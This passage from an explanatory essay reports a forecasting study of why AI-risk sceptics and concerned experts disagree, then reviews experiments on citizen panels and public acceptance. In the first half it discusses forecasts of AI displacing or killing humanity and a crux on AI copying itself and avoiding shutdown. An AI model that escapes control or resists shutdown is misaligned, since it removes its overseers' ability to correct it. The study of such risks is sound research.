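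| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Going by the last row, the concerned group put the chance of serious harm at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The groups differed mainly on when they expected it. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, although three sceptics thought it would never happen.

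Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 at about 90%, so this gap of four centuries did not come from doubts about AI's intelligence. But the sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also saw a 20% chance that people would build such AI but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

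This agreement is limited. A fall in well-being is far less severe than extinction, so the two groups may have been thinking mainly of different harms. Their estimates for the period before 2100 also still differed by a factor of more than four. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then, the concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics at 1%, so the gap doesn't depend on whether a few people might survive.

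Low forecasts did not always mean a lack of concern. One sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. Someone with this view could agree on policy with experts who gave higher forecasts, even if they never resolved the factual dispute.

### What makes a question a crux?

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, researchers will find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, she will raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 34%.

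These three numbers determine what she should think if researchers find nothing. Her current estimate has to be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

0.20 = (0.30 × 0.34) + (0.70 × b)

So b, her estimate if the answer is no, must be 0.098 ÷ 0.70, or 14%. A yes would raise her estimate by 14 points and a no would lower it by 6. The average size of the change is:

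(0.30 × 14) + (0.70 × 6) = 8.4 points

This makes the question a good crux for her. But she can't expect to become more worried overall, or less, because the possible changes cancel out:

(0.30 × 14) − (0.70 × 6) = 0

A coherent forecaster can expect to change her mind without knowing in which direction. The possible increases and decreases in her estimate, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must cancel out. Otherwise, she would already have a reason to change her estimate. Someone who says "I'm at 20%, but I expect to be at 30% once the evidence comes in" should be at 30% now.

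The same rule explains why sceptics can look immovable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The changes they expect, in percentage points, therefore have to be tiny.

Rosenberg and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic measure instead, on the grounds that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It treats a person's uncertainty about a probability p as:

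−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50% and falls to zero when someone is certain. The value of a crux is how much its answer would reduce this uncertainty on average. With logarithms to base 10, Ana's uncertainty is 0.217 now, and would be 0.278 after a yes and 0.176 after a no. The weighted average after an answer is 0.207, so the crux would remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average.

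That sounds much worse than an average change of 8.4 points. If Ana learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, her estimate would change by 32 points on average, and 8.4 is 26% of this. The same crux can therefore look fairly useful or nearly useless depending on the measure.

### Which cruxes did they find?

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising questions, and about an hour on each of four. Each person's best crux would have removed 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. These figures are probably too high, because choosing the best of more than 30 hurried forecasts tends to select errors as well as good cruxes.

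The table shows six of the questions. Each figure is a group's median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together as Ana's do.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptical | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptical group's risk estimate: if yes / if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will an evaluator find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
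| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution for making AI safe? | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
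| Will top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100? | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour or a plausible means of killing everyone. Some popular topics mattered to neither group. The median participant in each would not change their estimate of the risk after seeing faster American economic growth, a legal requirement to test AI before its release, or a split between Democrats and Republicans over the issue.

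An answer that changes one person's mind may not bring them closer to an opponent, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between every pair of opponents. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown.

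For the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the calculation went like this:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would bring them closer. The researchers combined the pair's two forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes. Using a logarithmic measure, they concluded that the question would on average close 5.35% of the gap, taking it from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. By either method, the question would close about a twentieth of the disagreement,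 though it was one of the best that 22 people found in eight weeks.

Yael would not expect even this much convergence. If the chance of a yes is 31.5%, as she thinks, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the gap shrinks to about 20.9. Blake would barely move whatever happened, and the expected convergence comes entirely from the possibility that Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes.

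Other questions would probably drive opponents further apart. The worst was whether the five AI safety researchers would become less worried. In the median pair, a concerned participant's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to about 34% after a no, while a sceptic's would stay near zero either way. Both thought a no more likely, so they could expect their disagreement to grow.

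People may also agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. Ten participants thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Concerned participants were also split over the METR question, because a yes would mean that dangerous abilities had arrived early but also that the tests were working.

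These numbers are rough. The organisers asked the METR question twice, with slightly different wording, and the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a yes was 40% after ten minutes' thought but 25% after an hour's. They also asked about each event separately, so they didn't measure the effect of several surprises together, which might change minds more than any one of them would.

### Why did they stay so far apart?

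Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups had different views of the world as well as of AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans appeared. Both observations are true of the past, but deciding which is the better guide to the future takes judgement that neither group could easily put into words.

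The groups also differed in how much they trusted long chains of reasoning. If extinction requires five events in sequence, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the overall risk is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the overall risk is 59%. A modest disagreement about every step therefore becomes a much larger one about the overall risk. The result also depends on which outcome is thought to require the chain of events, and the concerned group thought it was survival that required many things to go right.

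The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments unless real events supported them. This may be sensible, since elaborate predictions have often failed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group might rely on theory because it was predicting something without precedent, not because it preferred theory. Another reader asked whether the group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If it didn't, its trust in this one might be special pleading. The study didn't test this because it covered only AI.

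The choice of participants made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament where they could read arguments for AI risk, and the organisers picked them because their forecasts were still below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety, and changing their minds could have meant doubting their careers. The study therefore shows how hard it is to move people who have already resisted persuasion. It provides much less evidence about undecided experts, who might behave more like the undecided members of a debate audience.

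Social influence probably matters as well. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. This could be conformity, or it could be a sensible use of evidence, because someone with good judgement who changes their mind has probably learned something. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely but could not test it.

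The experts and superforecasters had different social networks. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Someone surrounded by worried people will hear more and better arguments for worrying, even without any pressure to conform.

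A lack of discussion now looks like the weakest of these explanations. The sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the project, yet their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. It is harder to choose between different worldviews and the search for confirming evidence, both proposed by Karger and colleagues, because either could lead people to hear good arguments and keep their views. The two could be distinguished if events settled the question, because people with honest but different starting points should then move towards the answer, while people protecting their beliefs should find reasons not to.

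Debaters come to believe whichever side they have to defend, and most of the self-described experts at the Harvard event did not change their answers. Working with opponents at least avoids the pressure to win, and it gave these participants a much clearer picture of where they disagreed. It did not give them the new evidence that the sceptics kept asking for.

### Has anything since shown who was right?

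Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
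| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This seems to favour the experts, who gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. The experts did worse on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts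 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

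The institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters agreed about the long-term dangers. They didn't, and the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. A good record on these questions is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100. It might become more useful in 2030, when the next large group of questions comes due, because they will test forecasts made up to eight years ahead.

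Even if the experts clearly predicted AI progress better than the sceptics, much of the dispute would remain. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at most work by 2100. They doubted that it would then want to kill everyone, or be able to. Faster progress is evidence against their view that AI would take centuries to displace humans, but an AI system winning a gold medal in mathematics is not evidence about what it would do with power.

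The cruxes from the 2023 study were meant to help answer that question, but it is too early to treat any of them as resolved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside four leading companies, which is related to the best crux but not the same question. An evaluator could resolve that crux as a yes at any time, but it can't resolve as a no until the end of 2030. A no is the result that would bring Blake's and Yael's views closer together.

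## Do people accept a decision more readily after such an event?

People can accept a decision without changing their minds about the risk. Psychologists who study procedural fairness have long argued that people accept a decision that goes against them more easily if they had a say beforehand. But almost nobody sits on a citizen panel, so to make a decision acceptable to a whole country, a panel would have to impress people who only hear about it.

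Researchers used to study mainly the panel members. Van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and judged the evidence tentative for most effects on outsiders and for long-term effects on members. Since then, several teams have run survey experiments that randomly vary whether the decision people read about involved a mini-public.

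Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021), in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people saw a process with a mini-public as more legitimate than one that excluded citizens, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who volunteered. Random selection makes a mini-public expensive and, according to its supporters, fair, so the result was disappointing for them.

### What if the government ignores the panel?

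Two larger experiments tested whether people's acceptance of a decision depends on what happens to a panel's advice. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. They then read that either parliament or voters in a referendum had decided against their preference. The experiment put everyone on the losing side because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it is made.

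All the respondents read about a decision that went against their view. A third read that no citizens' assembly had been involved, and another third that an assembly had recommended the decision. The rest read that an assembly had agreed with them but its advice had been rejected.

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) showed mock newspaper articles to 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In some versions, a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two ways to spend an extra €10 million on transport, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel. The people who read these versions included both those who liked the outcome and those who didn't.

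The table shows the effect of a panel compared with no panel. The Irish study used a 0-to-10 scale and the Flemish study a 1-to-7 scale, so the table puts both on a 100-point scale.

| What happened to the advice | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland: followed | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Ireland: overruled | +4.5 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Flanders: fully adopted | +10.7 | +7.5 |
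| Flanders: rejected | −10.7 | −8.8 |

The two studies found fairly similar, modest gains in acceptance from panels whose advice prevails. If the Irish answers roughly followed a bell curve, the average person who read about such a panel was more willing to accept the decision than about 59% of those who read about no panel. Holding a referendum instead of a parliamentary vote raised acceptance by 11.5 points, about twice the effect of such a panel.

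The assembly gave the decision some legitimacy but did not reduce disagreement about basic income. Respondents changed their own views about equally often in every version, so the assembly doesn't seem to have won acceptance by persuading them.

The studies found different effects when a panel's advice was rejected. In Flanders, ignoring a panel was clearly worse than never holding one, while in Ireland it did no measurable harm. Differences between the comparison groups may explain part of this. Everyone in the Irish study first read that the decision could go to a citizens' assembly, so a decision without one may have looked like a missed opportunity. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about a panel. The Flemish government had also set up its panel before rejecting the advice, which may have looked like bad faith. But apparent bad faith can't be the whole explanation, because in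 Ireland it made no significant difference whether politicians or voters overruled the assembly.

If the Flemish figures are right, a government that will either adopt all of a panel's advice or reject it needs at least a 54% chance of adopting it before it can expect acceptance to rise:

7.5p = 8.8(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.54

Support also fell when the Flemish government adopted only one of the two measures, by about 2.5 to 5 points depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 panels, in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. If the Flemish effects held across these cases, acceptance would change on average by no more than one point in either direction.

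This is only a rough guide, since real panels often make dozens of recommendations and it can be hard to tell whether a government has followed them. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, note that some researchers look for a panel's consequences in later national decisions, others in regional administration or in how visible the event was. But governments reject proposals often enough to matter. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and diluted or changed another 37%.

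The effects are probably smaller outside an experiment, because people pay less attention. Even in the Irish study, 22% of respondents could not correctly recall whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% got the final decision wrong. The results were similar among those who remembered everything. But most people in Britain had never heard of GM Nation?, so it could hardly have made them readier to accept the decision that followed.

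### How much depends on liking the result?

In 2022, a citizen panel of 100 randomly selected people who lived or worked in Luxembourg met over five weekends and made 56 recommendations on climate policy. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, then asked 1,777 residents about five of the more ambitious recommendations, including higher taxes on fossil fuels, fewer farm animals and lower speed limits. On average, residents rated the acceptability of carrying them out at 4.0 out of 10.

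Agreement with the proposals mattered far more to acceptance than anything else. Acceptance was 0.88 points higher for each extra point of agreement. Some of this link is almost automatic, because the survey asked people how far they agreed with a proposal and then how acceptable it would be for the authorities to implement it, and many people probably treated these as the same question.

People who disliked the proposals were more willing to see them carried out if they thought well of citizens' assemblies. Among people who liked the proposals, opinions about assemblies made little difference. Procedural fairness theory predicts this pattern, but the study did not assign opinions at random, so people who admire assemblies may be more willing to accept unwelcome policies for some other reason. Paulis and colleagues did adjust for education, political views and several other possible causes.

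In the Flemish experiment, respondents ranked eight transport measures before reading the article, so Van Dijk and Lefevere knew how much each person liked the outcome. A panel whose advice the government adopted made the process seem fairer to people at every level of satisfaction. But it did not significantly increase acceptance among those who got the measures they least wanted.

None of these studies was about a reactor or a GM crop. Procedural fairness may matter less to people living beside something they think could kill their children than to people who lose an argument over cycle lanes. In Ireland, a panel worked about equally well on people with strong and weak opinions, but the strongest opinion anyone could express was complete agreement or disagreement with a basic income.

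### Do people care how the panel was run?

Organisers put a lot of effort into balanced testimony, independent management and careful selection, but there is little sign that describing these features to outsiders makes them more willing to accept the decision.

Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, gave 2,992 people in Finland different descriptions of a real jury of 33 citizens that advised the environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. Some people learned that university researchers had organised the jury, that its members reflected the population, or that they had questioned experts. None of these details significantly raised overall trust in the jury, although people who read about how members were selected were more likely to expect diverse viewpoints and political influence.

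Reading one of the jury's recommendations raised trust by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The recommendation was to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising the price of other food. Few people are likely to object to that, so readers may have been responding to the content more than to the quality of the jury's reasoning, and a call for higher meat taxes might have had a different effect.

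*Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) found that people in the United States were, on average, uncertain about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them. Information about the panels' design did not increase trust, and one result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony reduced it. Yet the panels' conclusions improved voters' knowledge and influenced their opinions, largely regardless of whether the voters trusted the panels.

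People do react to an unrepresentative panel when they are shown the numbers. In a later Irish experiment on the same basic income scheme, a panel that matched the population made the process seem fairer. This gain fell by about half when people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by five percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points. Deviations of this size are common in real panels, but newspapers rarely report them.

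### The critics' argument

Critics of these events think this sort of acceptance is too easy to obtain, because the sponsor usually chooses the question. A ministry that pays for a panel or a round of meetings can ask how to introduce a technology safely without asking whether anyone needs it. Participants may then deliberate carefully and honestly about a question that excludes the opponents' main objection.

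Next, the event draws in the opposition. Campaigners have to prepare evidence, sit on steering groups and attend meetings, which leaves less time for organising protests. They also have to express their objections in terms the organisers can use, as Wynne thought had happened at Windscale. Those who refuse to take part look unreasonable. Finally, the minister announces much the same decision she would have made anyway, but it now has more authority because she can say that the public helped to make it, even though it was never seriously challenged.

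Böker argues in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* that a decision is democratically legitimate only if citizens actively demand that the authorities justify themselves. She objects that mini-publics may push that demand aside or even undermine it, because they can so easily serve the authorities.

There is good evidence for the claim about sponsors, since the French organisers in 1998 gave their GM panel's instructors themes drawn from an MP's interviews with experts. The claim that events absorb opposition is less reliable. Austria's official meetings on nuclear power helped opponents of nuclear power to recruit, and the months France spent on its GM panel gave new campaign groups time to form. The experiments give some support to the critics' claim about unearned authority, because a few sentences about an assembly made people more accepting even though they knew almost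 nothing about how well it was run.

In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), the science policy scholar Andy Stirling argues that experts and citizens can each close down a choice or open it up, and that this difference matters more than which group takes part. They close it down by producing a single recommendation that helps officials justify what they do, and open it up by showing how the best option depends on assumptions and values. A panel on GM crops would close down the choice if it reported only "approve them, with labels". It would open it up if it reported that approval makes sense for someone who mainly wants cheaper food and trusts the regulator, while a delay makes sense for someone who gives more weight to irreversible harm.

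A minister would find it harder to use the second report to avoid responsibility for a decision. Its effect would also be harder to test in an experiment like those in Ireland and Flanders, because it contains no single recommendation to follow or reject. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence on whether opening up a choice affects people's willingness to accept the eventual decision.

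In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011), Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, doubted that public meetings were a good way to involve people in science policy. Few people attend and, as in GM Nation?, those who do tend to be more interested and have stronger views than everyone else. This objection applies to an open meeting even if its sponsor is sincere.

Together with Jacobs and Kaufmann's result, this counts against using acceptance as a measure of quality. A self-selected meeting reflects public opinion much less accurately than a random panel, yet outsiders saw decisions as about equally legitimate after either one.

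### "To participate is to accept"

Some opponents have acted on the critics' argument by refusing to take part. The best-known case is the French national debate on nanotechnology, which ran from October 2009 to February 2010. The independent commission that also handled the later debate on new reactors organized it at the request of several ministries and planned 17 public meetings around the country. The debate covered products from sunscreen to computer chips, as well as possible effects on health and privacy.

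The most prominent opponents were Pièces et Main d'Œuvre ("Parts and Labour"), a small group from Grenoble, where a large research centre for nanotechnology had opened in 2006. Their slogan was "Participer, c'est accepter" ("To participate is to accept"). They thought the government had already made the choice that mattered, and that the meetings were meant to make people comfortable with it. They had some grounds for this, because the government had announced a nanotechnology investment programme only months before the debate began.

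Protesters shouted, whistled and unfurled banners at meeting after meeting. The organisers had to abandon the Grenoble meeting, and they moved some of the last discussions behind closed doors while the public followed online. Other critics of nanotechnology did take part, including environmental groups that wanted stricter rules.

The protesters were probably right that attending would have lent the debate some legitimacy, since a consultation open to everyone looks better if its fiercest opponents speak at it. They were also right that the main decisions did not depend on the debate. Even the most important new regulation, a duty on companies to declare the nanomaterials they make or import, was already in a law passed in August 2009, before the first meeting. The duty took effect in 2013.

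But disruption did harm that a quiet boycott would not have done. It kept other people from speaking, including some who shared the protesters' fears, and it drove the discussion behind closed doors. Austrian opponents of nuclear power had similar suspicions but had used the government's meetings to spread their case. They also had an easier target, since Austria had only one nuclear plant and voters could keep it from starting, while no single vote could have stopped nanotechnology.

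The boycott largely stopped the government from claiming that the nation had calmly discussed nanotechnology, but there is little sign that it led to less research, so whether it worked depends on what the protesters wanted. None of the experiments measured how much legitimacy a decision loses among outsiders when its main critics refuse to join the process, because none had participants read about such a case. Researchers could easily test this, and it matters more to campaigners than most of the design details that researchers have varied.

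### What the defenders say

Defenders of mini-publics can reply that critics compare them with an ideal public debate, when the usual alternative is a ministry that decides after talking to experts and lobbyists. Van Dijk and Lefevere compared a panel with a similar process, in which the government consulted experts and interest groups widely before deciding. When the government adopted the panel's advice, people still found the process fairer and the decision more acceptable, but their trust in the government's handling of transport was no longer significantly higher.

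Van Dijk, Pow and Marien argue in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people support a panel and its conclusions when they see its members as people like themselves. On this view, someone with no time to study radiation doses might sensibly give weight to the view of ordinary people who have studied them. In Ireland, the whole benefit was among people with little trust in politicians. Critics could see this as a way to pacify the discontented, but these are also the people who feel least represented by ordinary politics.

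Most defenders of citizen panels accept that a panel needs the right conditions. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025), which examines climate policy panels in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, emphasises strong political commitment, effective communication and careful thought about what the panel is for. Luxembourg met these conditions better than most countries. Its prime minister promised to bring the panel's work into policy discussions, a task force reviewed the recommendations, and the government added five new measures to its climate plan. Most residents still disliked the proposals in the survey, so good follow-up does not guarantee that the public will agree.

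The public does not seem to want panels to have the power to decide, even though a binding promise, like the one made before Austria's referendum, would counter the criticism that a panel is only for show. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Bächtiger reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them decide. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority behind each recommendation.

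People therefore seem to want panels to advise, but at least in Flanders they punished a government for not taking the advice. A government might avoid this by explaining publicly why it disagrees. The Irish and Flemish experiments did not test that, and it is probably the most useful thing to test next.

### Why the same event means different things in different countries

A panel can make a decision legitimate only if people think consulting a panel is a proper way to decide. In *Democracy at its best?* (2007), Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe compared consensus conferences on GM food in France, Norway and Denmark. They found that the countries had different ideas of what participation was for, how much lay knowledge was worth beside technical expertise, and what role a layperson should play. They therefore objected to evaluations that assume everyone wants the same thing from a consensus conference.

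In Denmark, the citizens' report was the main product. In France, where people traditionally expect elected representatives to speak for the general interest, the member of parliament who ran the conference also wrote his own report. Danes might have thought he was overshadowing the panel, while French voters might have questioned the authority of its 15 unelected members.

Experience with citizens' assemblies also matters. By 2022, Ireland had held or begun five official assemblies, and some of their proposals, including legal abortion and same-sex marriage, had become law after referendums. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that discussed abortion. Irish respondents who read that an assembly took part in a decision can therefore recall one that led to change. Americans are less likely to know of such an example, which may be one reason why Már and Gastil found more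 distrust. The Irish figures are therefore a poor guide to what a panel on reactors or AI would achieve in a country that has never had one.

### Accepted, or worth accepting?

All of these experiments measure whether people accept a decision, but no survey can show whether they should. Suppose a ministry hires 50 people to consider a new chemical plant, gives them only the company's safety data and doesn't let them recommend against it. If newspapers report only that "a citizens' panel approved the plant", acceptance might rise by about six points, as it did in Ireland, even though the neighbours would still have good reason to object.

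A fair process can also fail to win public acceptance. A panel might hear the best critics, choose its own questions and get a careful reply from the government, yet the public might be no more willing to accept the decision because it never heard of the panel or disliked the result. That would be a failure of communication or persuasion, but not a reason to think the decision was unfair.

One way to connect the two questions is to ask whether people would still accept the decision if they knew how the event had worked: who paid, who chose the question, which options were missing, who refused to come and what the government did with the advice. Acceptance by people who know these things is better evidence of a fair process than acceptance by people who have only seen a headline. It isn't proof, because informed people can approve of an unfair process that suits them. The Irish experiment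 on unrepresentative panels is a start on this question, since its respondents withdrew their approval once they knew that the other side had too many seats.
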